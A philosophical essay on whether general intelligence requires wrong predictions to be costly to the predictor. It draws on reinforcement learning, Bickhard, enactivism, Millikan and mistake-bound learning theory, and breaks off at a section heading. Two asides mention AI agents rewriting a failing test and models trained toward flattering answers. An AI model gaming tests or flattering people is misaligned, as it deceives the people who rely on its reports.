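# Whether general intelligence requires costly wrong predictions

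## The argument and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do the full range of intellectual work people do, including work it wasn't prepared for. Some researchers and philosophers doubt that present AI systems can become AGI, because these systems lose nothing by being wrong. An animal that misreads its surroundings goes hungry or gets hurt, whereas a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text, can give a wrong answer and carry on as before. If robust, adaptable intelligence develops only when wrong predictions are costly to the predictor, then a bigger model trained on more text would still lack it. The idea draws on reinforcement learning, theoretical biology and the philosophy of mind, and the people who hold parts of it do not all mean the same thing by "cost".

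### Two ways to learn mushrooms

Two learners practice telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. One forages, inspecting mushrooms and eating those it judges safe. The other labels photographs of mushrooms as safe or poisonous, and a teacher checks the labels against an answer key. With enough practice, the two may become equally accurate.

Both learners make *prediction errors*, which are differences between what a learner predicted and what happened. An *error signal* is information about a prediction error that reaches the learner and can change it. The forager often gets no error signal. If it mistakes an edible mushroom for a poisonous one and walks past, it has made a prediction error but never finds out. The labeller loses nothing when it is wrong, yet it gets a mark on every photograph, so it finds out about every prediction error.

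A *loss* is a number that a training procedure computes from errors and tries to reduce. When the forager eats a bad mushroom and gets sick, it certainly receives an error signal, but nobody has computed a loss. The labeller's teacher could compute one if the labeller gave probabilities instead of just a label. A common choice is −ln *p*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the right answer. If a mushroom is safe, a labeller that gave "safe" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, one that gave it 0.6 has a loss of about 0.51, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.30. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, illustrates the same idea with the colour of the sky. Someone who was fairly sure of blue but allowed for grey gets the most credit if the sky is blue, less if it is grey, and the least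 if it is black.

A *penalty* is a low or negative reward or score for a wrong answer. The labeller that gave "safe" a probability of 0.6 was right, so a teacher who deducts a point for each wrong answer would deduct nothing, even though the loss is well above zero. When the teacher does deduct a point, the labeller is still as able as it was before, and probably more so, because it can learn from the mark.

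A *cost to the agent* is a lasting reduction in its ability to keep functioning or to pursue its goals. A forager that eats a death cap, for example, may lose its liver. A *stake* is what the agent stands to lose if its prediction proves wrong, and it exists before anyone knows the outcome. A forager eating a mushroom that turns out to be safe had a stake but suffered no cost. If a frost destroys its winter food, the forager suffers a large cost but had no stake in any prediction, because it would have lost the food whatever it predicted.

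The harm a wrong prediction causes is separate from the information it gives about the error. Some mushroom poisons take days to act, by which time the forager has eaten a dozen other things and cannot tell which one did the harm. A forager that dies at once learns nothing. Marking an answer wrong, however, can give plenty of information without harming anyone. The dispute is over whether harm adds anything to the information.

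*Vulnerability* is a design or condition in which an agent's own mistakes can damage the machinery it thinks and acts with. If the poison clouds the forager's eyesight, for example, the forager will judge the next mushroom less well and may poison itself again. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, define vulnerability in terms of reinforcement learning. A *terminal state* is a state the agent cannot leave. An agent's *integrity* is its ability to avoid terminal states, given the current condition of its sensors, its actuators (the parts it acts with) and its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions). The agent is vulnerable to the extent that changes in its sensors, actuators or policy make a terminal state more likely.

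They point out that most simulated training contains nothing so final. When an episode ends, the simulator resets the agent and its surroundings and starts another. A game-playing program whose character falls off a cliff gets a low reward and starts again with everything it has learned intact. Under the definitions above, the low reward is a penalty but not a cost.

### How a language model learns

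Language models learn much as the labeller does, with existing text in place of the answer key. In the first and largest phase of training, the model processes a stretch of text and predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, walk through the machinery of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the words "Elephants don't play", such a model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the training text goes on with "chess", and the model had given "chess" a probability of 0.02. The loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. The training procedure then adjusts each of the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by a rule of this form:

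*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss, and ∂*L*/∂*w* measures how fast the loss would rise if the weight *w* rose slightly. Because of the minus sign, the weight moves in the direction that lowers the loss, and η, the learning rate, sets how far. In practice the procedure averages over many predictions before each adjustment. After enough adjustments, the model might give "chess" a probability of 0.2 in that place, for a loss of about 1.6.

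A later phase uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a learner tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow. A *reward* is the number the learner receives after acting and learns to increase over time. The method suits problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that has to pass tests. In one common recipe, the model produces several answers to the same problem, say eight, and the checker gives 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If two are right, the average reward is 0.25. The procedure then makes the right answers more probable, with a strength of 0.75 (their margin above the average), and the wrong answers less probable, with a strength of 0.25. Wrong answers therefore bring penalties that change the model, but the model usually ends up better at the task.

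Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed until somebody trains it again. Its errors can still affect what it does next, because it adds each token it produces to the text and processes that text before producing the next token. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in his interview *Richard Sutton*, gives the example of a model that begins a mathematics problem one way, writes that the approach is wrong, and starts over. Such a correction lasts only as long as the text does. Developers can make it last longer by having the model keep notes and process them again later, as Barandiaran and Almendros describe, but the notes don't change the weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that current models can learn from the text they are processing but lack persistent online learning. Researchers usually call this missing ability *continual learning*, meaning learning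 that continues while the system is in use, not only during training.

### The argument

The case against AI systems that have nothing to lose runs as follows.

1. General intelligence requires a system to correct itself in situations that its training did not cover.
2. Such correction requires predictions that can be wrong for the system itself, and not just for somebody watching it.
3. A prediction can be wrong for the system only if being wrong costs the system something.
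4. AI systems bear no such cost.
5. So AI systems are not generally intelligent.

The argument combines claims from several authors. Much of step 1 comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, who tells Patel that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, argues for step 2 on the ground that a system represents something only if it can detect its own errors. Two other philosophers come closest to step 3. John Haugeland, in Pagondiotis's interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), tied having thoughts about the world to "giving a damn" whether they fit it, and Brian Cantwell Smith wrote that the difference between right and wrong must matter to the system. Smith also comes closest to holding the whole argument. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith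 and the Promise of AI*, quotes him on step 4 (the systems "don't give a damn") and step 5 (nothing then available would lead to "genuine intelligence"). She agrees with him about chatbots, which in her view have no self for which anything is at stake.

None of these authors states step 3 exactly as it is worded above. Sutton requires a goal and a reward, which need not involve harm, and Bickhard requires errors that the system can detect. Haugeland and Smith write about commitment and caring. An argument from caring to harm needs the further premise that nothing can matter to a system that has nothing to lose. Barandiaran and Almendros come closest to stating this premise. In their account, a system has standards of its own only if it would fall apart without the right actions, a condition they call precariousness. They argue that ChatGPT is not precarious in this way and that the loss function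 that shaped it is entirely external to its own operations.

The five-step argument is valid. Each of the first three steps makes one thing a condition of another, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The weak point is the word "cost", which must mean the same thing in steps 3 and 4. If it means a penalty, step 4 is false, because reinforcement learning constantly penalises wrong answers. If it means a lasting reduction in the agent's ability to function or pursue its goals, step 4 seems true of the photograph labeller and most language models. But step 3 is then a strong claim that needs its own argument, because the labeller appears to make and correct mistakes without any such reduction.

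A similar confusion can arise about when correction happens. Step 1 concerns correction during use, but a language model is penalized during training. Someone who complains that a model's mistakes have no consequences for it may only mean that conversations don't change its weights. That is a real limitation, but continual learning would remove it without making the model vulnerable.

Step 4 has exceptions. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes an artificial agent with a simulated body that has health, takes damage and can die, although the body is a single quantity that only declines, and the test covered one scripted environment. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) describes an image classifier whose mistakes can impair its own later learning. So step 4 describes how developers build most AI systems today, but it doesn't limit what they could build. Other cases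 are borderline. If an AI agent has a fixed budget for a task and uses half of it on a bad guess, it has less left to finish with. That looks rather like a cost to the agent while the task lasts. Whether it lasts long enough to count depends on whether the agent is the model or the single run.

The conclusion is also open to dispute because "generally intelligent" has no agreed meaning. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, complain that people who talk about AGI disagree on what it is, and they doubt that humans are general either. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. Like the argument here, this definition makes the use of a prediction part of intelligence,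 but it requires benefits from predictions rather than losses from wrong ones. A forager that found food when it was right and suffered nothing when it was wrong could meet Chen's definition but would fail step 3. Chen also adopts the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's view that a definition of this kind is more or less satisfactory, never simply true or false. Carnap judged such definitions by their closeness to ordinary usage, exactness, usefulness to science and simplicity. A definition that made losses from wrong predictions part of intelligence would have to be judged by the same tests.

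### Causal and constitutive versions

Step 3 can be read as a claim about what produces good learners or about what an error is. On the *causal version*, it is an empirical fact that a system must bear costs to learn robustly. On the *constitutive version*, nothing counts as an error for a system unless the system bears costs.

Christov-Moore and colleagues defend something close to the causal version. They argue that a vulnerable and mortal agent drifts toward terminal states unless it acts, so it needs a drive toward *homeostasis*, keeping its internal states within the range it needs to go on working. Over a long life in a changing world, the best way to serve that drive is to keep many future options open. To do that, the agent has to model what causes what, including the state of its own sensors and limbs and how reliable its own predictions are. Such models carry over to new situations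 better than habits fitted to one task. They add that an agent flexible enough to change for the better when its surroundings change drastically must also have some exposure to changes for the worse. Their paper proposes this argument and a research programme, but reports no new experiment. Experiments could refute each step, though. For instance, an agent might learn equally good causal models simply because a training procedure scored it on prediction across many environments.

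The standard example for the constitutive version is a bacterium swimming toward sugar, which Barandiaran and Almendros use to explain what they mean by an agent. The bacterium's metabolism continually rebuilds the membrane and chemistry that make up the cell. Sugar keeps this process going and certain poisons stop it, so sugar is good and poison bad by a standard that comes from the bacterium's own make-up rather than from an observer. A wrong turn is therefore a mistake for the bacterium itself. When a language model picks an unlikely token, the standard that makes this a mistake comes from the people who chose the text and the loss function. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models are automata and not autonomous agents. They do not conclude that the models lack intelligence, and anyone who wants to draw that further conclusion has to rely on steps 1 and 2.

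Evidence against the causal version need not count against the constitutive version. If the labeller did as well as the forager in a forest with species it had never seen, and kept doing so as the species changed, that would be strong evidence against the causal version. A defender of the constitutive version could still reply that the labeller's wrong answers are wrong by the teacher's standard and that it has no standard of its own. This reply protects the constitutive version from refutation, but if the two learners would behave alike in every situation, calling only the forager "generally intelligent" doesn't help predict what either will do.

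The causal version could claim either that costs *help* or, much more strongly, that they are *necessary*. Man and colleagues report some support for the modest claim. Their vulnerable classifier did far better than a conventional one when the meanings of the labels kept changing rapidly, and slightly worse when they stayed the same. The stronger claim can't be established by any number of successes among learners that bear costs, because a learner without costs might do as well, and one clear case of such a learner would refute the claim. It also leaves open who has to bear the costs. The teacher's answer key exists because people once ate the wrong mushrooms and others took note, so the labeller benefits from poisonings it didn't suffer.

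Testing even the modest thesis requires a fair comparison. Unlike the labeller, the forager is exposed to poison, but it also chooses which mushrooms to inspect, can turn them over and smell them, and keeps learning for as long as it lives. If the forager judged mushrooms better, any of these differences could be the reason. To show that the poison was the reason, an experimenter would have to give the labeller the same freedom to explore and the same chance to keep learning, and then see whether the forager still did better.

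## When a prediction is wrong for the system that made it

The constitutive version of the argument rests on two claims: correction requires predictions that can be wrong for the system itself (step 2), and only a cost can make a prediction wrong in this way (step 3). A stopped clock, by contrast, is wrong only for someone who uses it to tell the time. It is right twice a day, but nothing inside it changes at those moments. If a language model's false statements are false only in the way the clock is wrong, the model has no errors of its own to correct. Several philosophers accept this reasoning, but they disagree about what a system would need to have errors of its own, and not all of them mention a cost.

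### How an action can be false

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher at Lehigh University, gives the most detailed argument for step 2. He begins with a problem that faces any animal with more than one option. A frog that sees a fly can flick out its tongue and eat, but if it also sees the shadow of a hawk, it can jump into the water. It needs some internal indication of what it can do at the moment, and it needs to choose by what each action would lead to. The rest of the argument goes like this:

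- Choosing an action for its expected outcome presupposes that the surroundings are of a kind that will produce that outcome.
- The presupposition can be false, even though nothing in the frog spells it out.
- When it is false, the action may not produce the expected outcome.
- The frog can register this failure, because the expected outcome is a state of the frog itself.
- Something can be right for the frog only if it can also be wrong for the frog, and only what can be right or wrong for the frog represents anything to it.

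Bickhard's term for an error that a system can find in this way is *system-detectable error*.

The expected outcome has to be an internal state. If the frog first had to represent an outcome in the outside world, the theory would be using representation to explain representation. Bickhard's *Robots and Representations* describes how a machine could avoid this circle by using pointers, which are stored addresses of other parts of a program. Suppose a robot has a routine that rolls it forward until something presses its bumper. One pointer picks out the routine, and another picks out a memory location that will hold a 1 if the bumper is pressed within two seconds. If a wall is just ahead, the location ends up holding a 1. If the robot faces an open doorway, the location still holds a 0 after two seconds, and the program can use that to select another routine. Starting the routine at the doorway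 presupposed something solid ahead, which was false, even though no part of the robot stands for a wall.

Bickhard thinks the usual theories of representation cannot explain how a system detects its own errors. On a simple version of these theories, an internal state represents cows because cows cause it. Suppose that one dark night a horse causes it. Perhaps the state means "cow or horse on a dark night", in which case it is correct. Or perhaps it is supposed to mean "cow", but only an observer who can see both the animal and the state could say so. An old sceptical argument makes the difficulty general by claiming that nobody can ever detect their own errors, because checking a representation against the world would require some other access to the world. Bickhard replies that people and animals plainly do learn from their errors, so any theory on which they couldn't must be wrong. His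 own theory avoids the problem because the frog can compare the state it expected to be in with the state it is in.

This comparison will not catch every mistake. Frogs also snap at small lead pellets. If a frog expects only to swallow something, a pellet meets that expectation and the frog detects nothing wrong. Eating lead still seems to be a mistake, so the standard that makes it one must come from something other than the frog's expectation.

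### Where staying alive comes in

In *The Interactivist Model*, Bickhard finds that standard by distinguishing two ways things last. An atom lasts even in isolation, and changes only if something hits it hard enough. A candle flame needs constant exchange with its surroundings and goes out if sealed off. The flame also helps to keep itself going, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax, keeps the temperature high enough for burning, and draws in fresh air. Bickhard says that a process serves a function for such a system insofar as it helps the system continue to exist. Functions are therefore relative to a system. A parasite's heart, for example, serves a function for the parasite but not for the host.

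A candle flame can't do anything different when the wax runs low, but a bacterium can change what it does when the sugar around it decreases. It keeps swimming while the sugar is increasing, and when the sugar is decreasing it tumbles, which points it in a new direction. Bickhard calls such a system recursively self-maintenant, meaning that it can change what it does so as to keep maintaining itself in changed conditions. He finds the simplest kind of representation here, because swimming on presupposes that there is more sugar ahead, and there may not be. In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard counts an action as appropriate if, under the existing conditions, it is likely to help the system continue to exist. By that standard, a frog makes a mistake when it eats a lead pellet, because it can't live on lead.

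Detection gives a system access to its errors, but they are errors because the system has to maintain itself. Bickhard's view of machines depends on which of these he is considering. In *Robots and Representations* he writes that moderately complex robots naturally have representations that are representations for the robot, and he sets no condition about survival. But in a later interview, *Dr. Mark Bickhard* (Faggella, 2015), he says that IBM's question-answering system Watson could not think, partly because it doesn't interact with the world but more fundamentally because "computers simply aren't normative". He says every part of a robot is like a rock, which can sit at equilibrium for billions of years. He allows that future robots of another kind "might have a stake in the world".

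Comparing a robot to a rock doesn't settle whether the robot has anything to lose. A robot that misjudges the distance to its charger will stop, but someone can recharge it later with everything it has learned intact. Some bacteria can also revive after surviving for years as spores with almost no metabolism, and nobody concludes that they have nothing to lose. A better contrast is that bacteria make and repair their own parts, while present robots mostly don't.

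### What learning requires

Bickhard's claim about learning requires only that a system can detect its errors. He writes in *Robots and Representations*, "Only anticipations can be falsified; therefore only anticipations can be learned." A learner cannot know in advance which new ways of acting will work, so it has to try some, detect which ones fail, and drop those. If a system changes but cannot detect error, Bickhard regards the result as designed in advance, not learned.

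This reasoning doesn't require the failure to hurt. The philosopher Karl Popper, who also thought that knowledge grows by trial and the elimination of error, thought humans had a great advantage because their theories can die in their place. In *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning*, Thomas (2025) builds on Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, and argues that a lack of theory, not of data or scale, holds back progress toward AGI.

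Bickhard denies that ordinary neural networks detect their own errors. In *Interactivism*, he treats a network's internal pattern of activity as the product of "trained transduction", the conversion of one kind of signal into another. A network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs responds differently to the two, and this difference could help a larger system decide what to expect. But the sorting is not itself an expectation, so nothing that happens next can falsify it.

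This describes a picture classifier fairly well, but it is less clear that it describes a language model. During training, a procedure compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens, and that procedure can be regarded either as part of the learner or as its teacher. The comparison stops when training does, which is part of what Sutton means when he complains that language models are not surprised by what happens next. But a model in use can still write code that is meant to pass a test, run the test, get an error message and try a different approach. In that case it has acted, received the result as input, and changed what it does because of the mismatch. This meets most of what Bickhard requires for error detection, although the model's weights don't change.

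### Mattering and mortality

The *enactive* approach takes the other half of Bickhard's theory further. Enactivists hold that mind arises from the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. Bickhard (2016) writes in *Inter- and En- activism* that both approaches began around 1970 and share the insight that cognition is intrinsic to living systems. He thinks enactivists focus too much on how an organism is closed in on itself and too little on how it interacts with its environment.

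The philosopher Hans Jonas is an early source of the enactive view. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he argued that an organism exists only by continually replacing its own matter, so it needs things from the world and may fail to get them. Because of this need, how things go matters to it. Jonas contrasted organisms with self-guiding machines such as target-seeking torpedoes, which correct their course by feedback but need nothing and serve the purposes of the people who launch them. Evan Thompson, in *Mind in Life* (2007), makes a similar point about the bacterium's sugar, which is food only in relation to an organism that can live on it. An organism's dependence on things it may fail to get is the precariousness that Barandiaran and Almendros find missing in ChatGPT.

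On Ezequiel Di Paolo's account, as on Bickhard's, a system that can die has errors of its own only if it can also detect that things are going badly. The older enactive theory relied on *autopoiesis*, a living cell's continual production of itself. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, because a cell either keeps producing itself or dies. While the cell lives, autopoiesis alone doesn't make one direction better than another, and the cell could drift toward death without detecting this. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Di Paolo therefore added the requirement of adaptivity, which means that an organism must be able to detect that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and act before it reaches them.

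Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher, uses these ideas to argue against artificial agency in *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2024). He argues that organisms can have goals of their own because they manufacture themselves, whereas somebody else gives an algorithm its target. Organisms also have no division between software and hardware, while engineers design computers so that the same program can run on many machines. Organisms live in what he calls a large world, where most problems are undefined, and algorithms work in a small world, where somebody has already defined the problem. He concludes that algorithms of the present kind are very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence.

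The last of these contrasts is the easiest to test, and it has weakened. When a company asks an AI agent to find out why its website is slow, the agent has to work out for itself what the problem is. Jaeger could correctly answer that the company still set the goal, but then the argument depends entirely on self-manufacture, and the contrast between large and small worlds adds little.

*Large Models of What?* (2024) applies the enactive view to language, using the example of algospeak, the coded wording people use online to get past automated moderation. People who write this way have something at stake, because the software may remove a post it catches, and a post that is too obscure will fail to reach its readers. The paper concludes that inflated claims about the agency of language models come from misunderstanding both human language and the models.

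Giving a machine a body is not enough for enactivists either. *Enactive artificial intelligence* cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks's remark that, despite the progress since the late 1980s, animals still behaved far more robustly and flexibly than any artificial system. But this is evidence about performance, so it is relevant to the causal version of the claim and not to the constitutive one.

The main difficulty for this view is that survival is a poor standard of truth. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle is usually wrong about there being a fox, but it may live longer for it. An astronomer can be wrong about the distance of a galaxy even though her survival doesn't depend on it. Bickhard's *The Interactivist Model* gives part of an answer by explaining how expectations can build on one another until they concern whole objects or even numbers. A child who sees a toy block expects that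 turning it over will bring the far side into view, and that the block will still be in the toy box tomorrow. A process that tries something three times before giving up is an instance of the number three, and a second process that monitors the first could represent that number. This may well explain how a system can be wrong about blocks and numbers, but such errors are unmet expectations that are only very indirectly connected with survival.

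### Caring about the truth

John Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn was about commitment and had little to do with survival. He used chess to explain it in *Truth and Rule-Following* (1998). If a bishop appears to move straight along a row, a chess player has to find out whether she misread the board, her opponent broke the rules, or they aren't playing chess at all. Only people who insist on settling such questions are dealing with bishops rather than pieces of wood. Similarly, when an instrument gives a reading that their theory rules out, scientists check the instrument, repeat the measurement and look for a mistake in the theory. If nothing works, they may have to give up an entire way of doing research. They need enough commitment to keep it after the first odd reading, but not so much that no reading could ever make them give it up.

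A scientist whose prediction is wrong could lose a theory, and perhaps her life's work, but her survival isn't at stake. On Haugeland's account, being mortal doesn't give an animal an advantage over a computer, and he denied that nonhuman animals have this kind of responsibility for getting things right.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith drew on Haugeland to distinguish *reckoning*, the calculation and pattern recognition that computers do superbly, from *judgment*, deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. A system with judgment has to know the difference between the world and its own representation of it, and defer to the world when the two conflict. A program that detects tumours in scans might be more accurate than any radiologist and still, in Smith's view, be only reckoning, because it does not grasp that there is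 a patient its output might be wrong about.

If "cost" in step 3 just means that the system cares whether it is right, then step 3 follows almost directly from Haugeland's and Smith's views. But step 3 then has nothing to do with bodies, harm or death, and step 4 becomes a claim about whether AI systems care. One could look for signs of caring in how a system responds when the world conflicts with its expectations. For example, an AI agent that gets an impossible test result might check its own work and report the problem instead of rewriting the test. Smith would probably want more than this behaviour, and it is hard to say what more he could ask for, but making the system mortal would not supply it.

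### A thermostat that melts and a network that corrects itself

A thermostat fixed to a boiler can bear the cost of an error without detecting it. If it reads too low, it leaves the burner on, the boiler overheats, and the thermostat melts. That is a cost in the full sense. The thermostat is even vulnerable, because once it begins to melt, it reads less accurately and is more likely to keep melting. Yet it never corrects a reading, and nobody would call it intelligent. Adding a cost to a system that can't detect its errors therefore does nothing to make it intelligent. This doesn't refute step 3, which says only that cost is necessary. An enactivist would say that the thermostat has nothing to lose because it never maintained itself. But Bickhard's flame does maintain itself, and it has no errors of its own either.

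Now imagine a small network that receives a temperature reading every minute, as the number of degrees by which a room is warmer than the air outside. It forecasts the next reading by multiplying the current one, *x*, by a weight *w*. When the next reading arrives, it subtracts the forecast to get an error *e* and adjusts the weight:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + η × *e* × *x*

Suppose the room is cooling so that each reading is 0.9 times the one before. The network starts with *w* = 1 and η = 0.001. At a reading of 20 it forecasts 20. The next reading is 18, so the error is −2 and the weight falls to 0.96. The network then forecasts 17.28, but the actual reading is 16.2, and the weight falls to about 0.94, closer to the correct value of 0.9. The network has detected its errors and improved without losing anything. An engineer could also let it control a heater and forecast the effects of its own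 actions, in case Bickhard objects that it only watches, and it would still lose nothing by being wrong.

A better objection is that nothing inside the network determines which changes count as learning and which as a malfunction. If the plus sign were replaced with a minus sign, the same machinery would drive the weight away from 0.9. The designer chose the plus sign because they wanted accurate forecasts. By contrast, a mutant bacterium with its switch reversed, so that it tumbles when sugar is increasing and swims on when it is decreasing, starves whether or not a designer disapproves.

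Bickhard's argument for step 2 needs only detection. To explain why a detected mismatch is an *error*, and not just a difference between two numbers, he also needs self-maintenance, meaning that the system has to keep itself going. But a self-maintaining system's wrong predictions need not be costly in the sense of step 3. If a bacterium in a rich broth tumbles when it should have kept swimming, it wastes a tiny amount of energy and is no worse off a second later. Bickhard's argument does not require most wrong predictions to do the system lasting damage.

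Steps 2 and 3 also rely on different meanings of "wrong for the system". In step 2, it has to mean wrong in a way the system can detect, because correction depends on detection. Step 3 is plausible only if it means wrong by the system's own standard. The little network is wrong in the first sense and arguably not in the second, yet it still corrects itself. Anyone who uses both steps therefore has to show that correcting errors in unfamiliar situations requires a standard of one's own, and neither Bickhard nor the enactivists have shown that.

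### Functions from selection and training

The standard can also come from a thing's function. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, beginning with *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), argued that function depends on history. Kidneys have the function of filtering blood because earlier kidneys filtered blood, and this helped produce the kidneys that exist now. A state can then misrepresent the world by failing to do what earlier states of its kind did when they succeeded.

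In a well-known example, some bacteria of northern waters contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. This leads them down, away from the oxygen-rich water near the surface, which is poisonous to them. If a bar magnet is held above one, it swims up toward the oxygen. On Millikan's theory, its internal magnet is then misrepresenting the direction of safe water. The bacterium cannot detect this. Nor does the harm make it an error, because a bacterium rescued in time would have misrepresented the direction in the same way. If Millikan is right, step 3 is false.

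In *The Interactivist Model*, Bickhard objects to Millikan's theory using her own example of a lion that comes into existence by chance, identical in every molecule to a lion in the zoo. Its heart pumps blood just as well, but on Millikan's theory the heart has no function because it has no evolutionary history. Since the two lions behave identically, Bickhard concludes that functions in Millikan's sense have no effect on anything. He adds that a new organ has to be useful before selection can favour it, so usefulness must come before history. He also objects that a frog cannot consult the history of its species to find out what its internal states are supposed to represent.

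The point about usefulness is good, and it suggests that self-maintenance does come first in biology. The other two points are weaker. A perfect forgery of a banknote will buy as much as a real one, but the two still differ in their history. The frog can correct a missed strike without knowing where its standard of success came from, just as Bickhard's own frog can do so without a theory of thermodynamics.

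Millikan's approach also extends from evolution to learning. Fred Dretske held that an internal state can acquire its function when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. Bickhard replies that the organism has no access to the correlation between the state and the world, so the correlation cannot cause the change. But a correlation can change a neural network during training without the network having access to it. If whiskers had not appeared with cats in the training pictures, training would not have strengthened the network's connection between the two.

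Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply this kind of theory to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They argue that the vectors inside a model, which are long lists of numbers, can be about things in the world if they meet two conditions. A vector needs the right causal and informational links to the world, and a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. The links can run through human writing. Predicting the next token does not obviously provide such a function, because success depends on matching the text, whether or not the text is true. But developers also train models on people's preferences among answers, and people often prefer true ones. If training kept an internal state because it helped the model give true answers, a false answer is a misrepresentation rather than just an unlikely string of words. Mollo and Millière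 think that predicting text could have the same effect by itself in a few areas. They hold that having a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's vectors to be about the world.

The argument depends on what training rewarded. If raters preferred an answer because it was flattering, then the states that produced it have the function of pleasing people, and a false answer that pleases them fulfils that function.

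Enactivists have a more general reply, which is that training gives a language model a function only in the way that manufacture gives one to a can opener. A can opener that slips fails only by its owner's standard. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because training has shaped a model's internal states to carry information and a can opener has no such states. If the objection is simply that the model's standard came from outside, it would also apply to bacteria, which did not choose to need sugar. There is still a real difference, because a bacterium that kept failing would fall apart, while a model runs just as well however often it is wrong. This explains why sugar matters to the bacterium, but Mollo and Millière were asking what makes an answer false, and a history of selection may be enough for that.

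## When learning requires making costly mistakes

According to the causal version of the argument, a system must bear costs to learn robustly. This combines the claims that a learner must sometimes be wrong and that its mistakes must be costly to it. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how well any learner could possibly do, supports the first claim in a wide range of cases. Whether it supports the second depends mostly on how the learner finds out the right answer.

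### When the learner always finds out the answer

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) studies a learner that answers a series of yes-or-no questions and finds out after each one whether it was right. The learner starts with a list of hypotheses, one of which is correct, and each hypothesis gives an answer to every question. A simple method for this learner is the halving algorithm, which gives the answer that most hypotheses on the list give, then crosses off every hypothesis that turns out to have answered wrongly.

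It is easy to prove that this learner makes few mistakes. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of the hypotheses on the list gave the same wrong answer, and they all come off. If the list begins with *N* hypotheses, at most *N*/2ᵐ are left after *m* mistakes. The correct hypothesis never comes off, so *N*/2ᵐ is at least 1, which means that

*m* ≤ log₂ *N*

A learner with 1,024 hypotheses therefore makes at most 10 mistakes, no matter how many questions it answers or what order they come in.

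In general, no method can avoid mistakes altogether. Littlestone imagined an adversary who makes up the answers along the way and only has to keep them consistent with at least one hypothesis. Suppose the hypotheses cover every possible way of answering ten particular questions, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. The adversary can ask all ten questions and tell the learner each time that it was wrong, forcing ten mistakes, because some hypothesis fits whatever answers result. Littlestone proved that the best possible learner makes exactly as many mistakes, in the worst case, as an adversary can force in this way. This number is now called the Littlestone dimension, and it can be far smaller than log₂ *N*. For example, if there are 1,024 questions, and each of 1,024 hypotheses answers yes to a different one and no to all the others, the learner can answer no until it is wrong once, which reveals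 the correct hypothesis.

Ray Solomonoff proved a similar bound in 1978 for a learner that predicts with probabilities and considers every computable hypothesis, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* gives a general version. If the shortest program that computes the true probabilities is *K* bits long, the expected sum of the learner's squared errors over an endless sequence is at most *K* ln 2. For a program of 1,000 bits, that is about 693. No computer can run this learner exactly, but the bound shows that a learner can consider every computable hypothesis and still have a limited expected total error.

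Errors are unavoidable in these settings, but the theorems don't require them to harm the learner. In the halving proof, a mistake helps the learner only because it eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses, and it would eliminate the same ones whether or not it did any harm. Littlestone also mentions a setting in which the learner trains before it starts work, and only its mistakes at work are counted.

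A learner can also avoid mistakes if it can decline to answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a learner that answers only when all the hypotheses on its list agree, so it is never wrong. Otherwise it says "I don't know" and is then shown the right answer, which rules out at least one hypothesis. A learner that starts with *N* hypotheses therefore says "I don't know" at most *N* − 1 times. But this is slow, since with 1,024 hypotheses it may say so 1,023 times, whereas the halving learner would make at most 10 mistakes.

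Allowing a learner a few mistakes can greatly reduce how often it has to say "I don't know". Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, compare the problem to finding the highest floor of a 100-storey building from which you can drop an egg without breaking it. With one egg, you have to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, which may take 100 drops. With two eggs, you can skip floors until the first one breaks, and about 14 drops are enough. Similarly, a learner that may make one mistake can risk an answer when only a few hypotheses disagree with it, because if the answer is wrong, only those few are left. With 1,024 hypotheses, one permitted mistake reduces the number of times the learner has to say "I don't know" from 1,023 to about 45, and four permitted mistakes reduce it to 20.

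It is partly true that a learner that refuses to be wrong learns slowly. But the benefit of a mistake depends on how many hypotheses it rules out, and it can rule them out without doing any harm.

### When only acting reveals the answer

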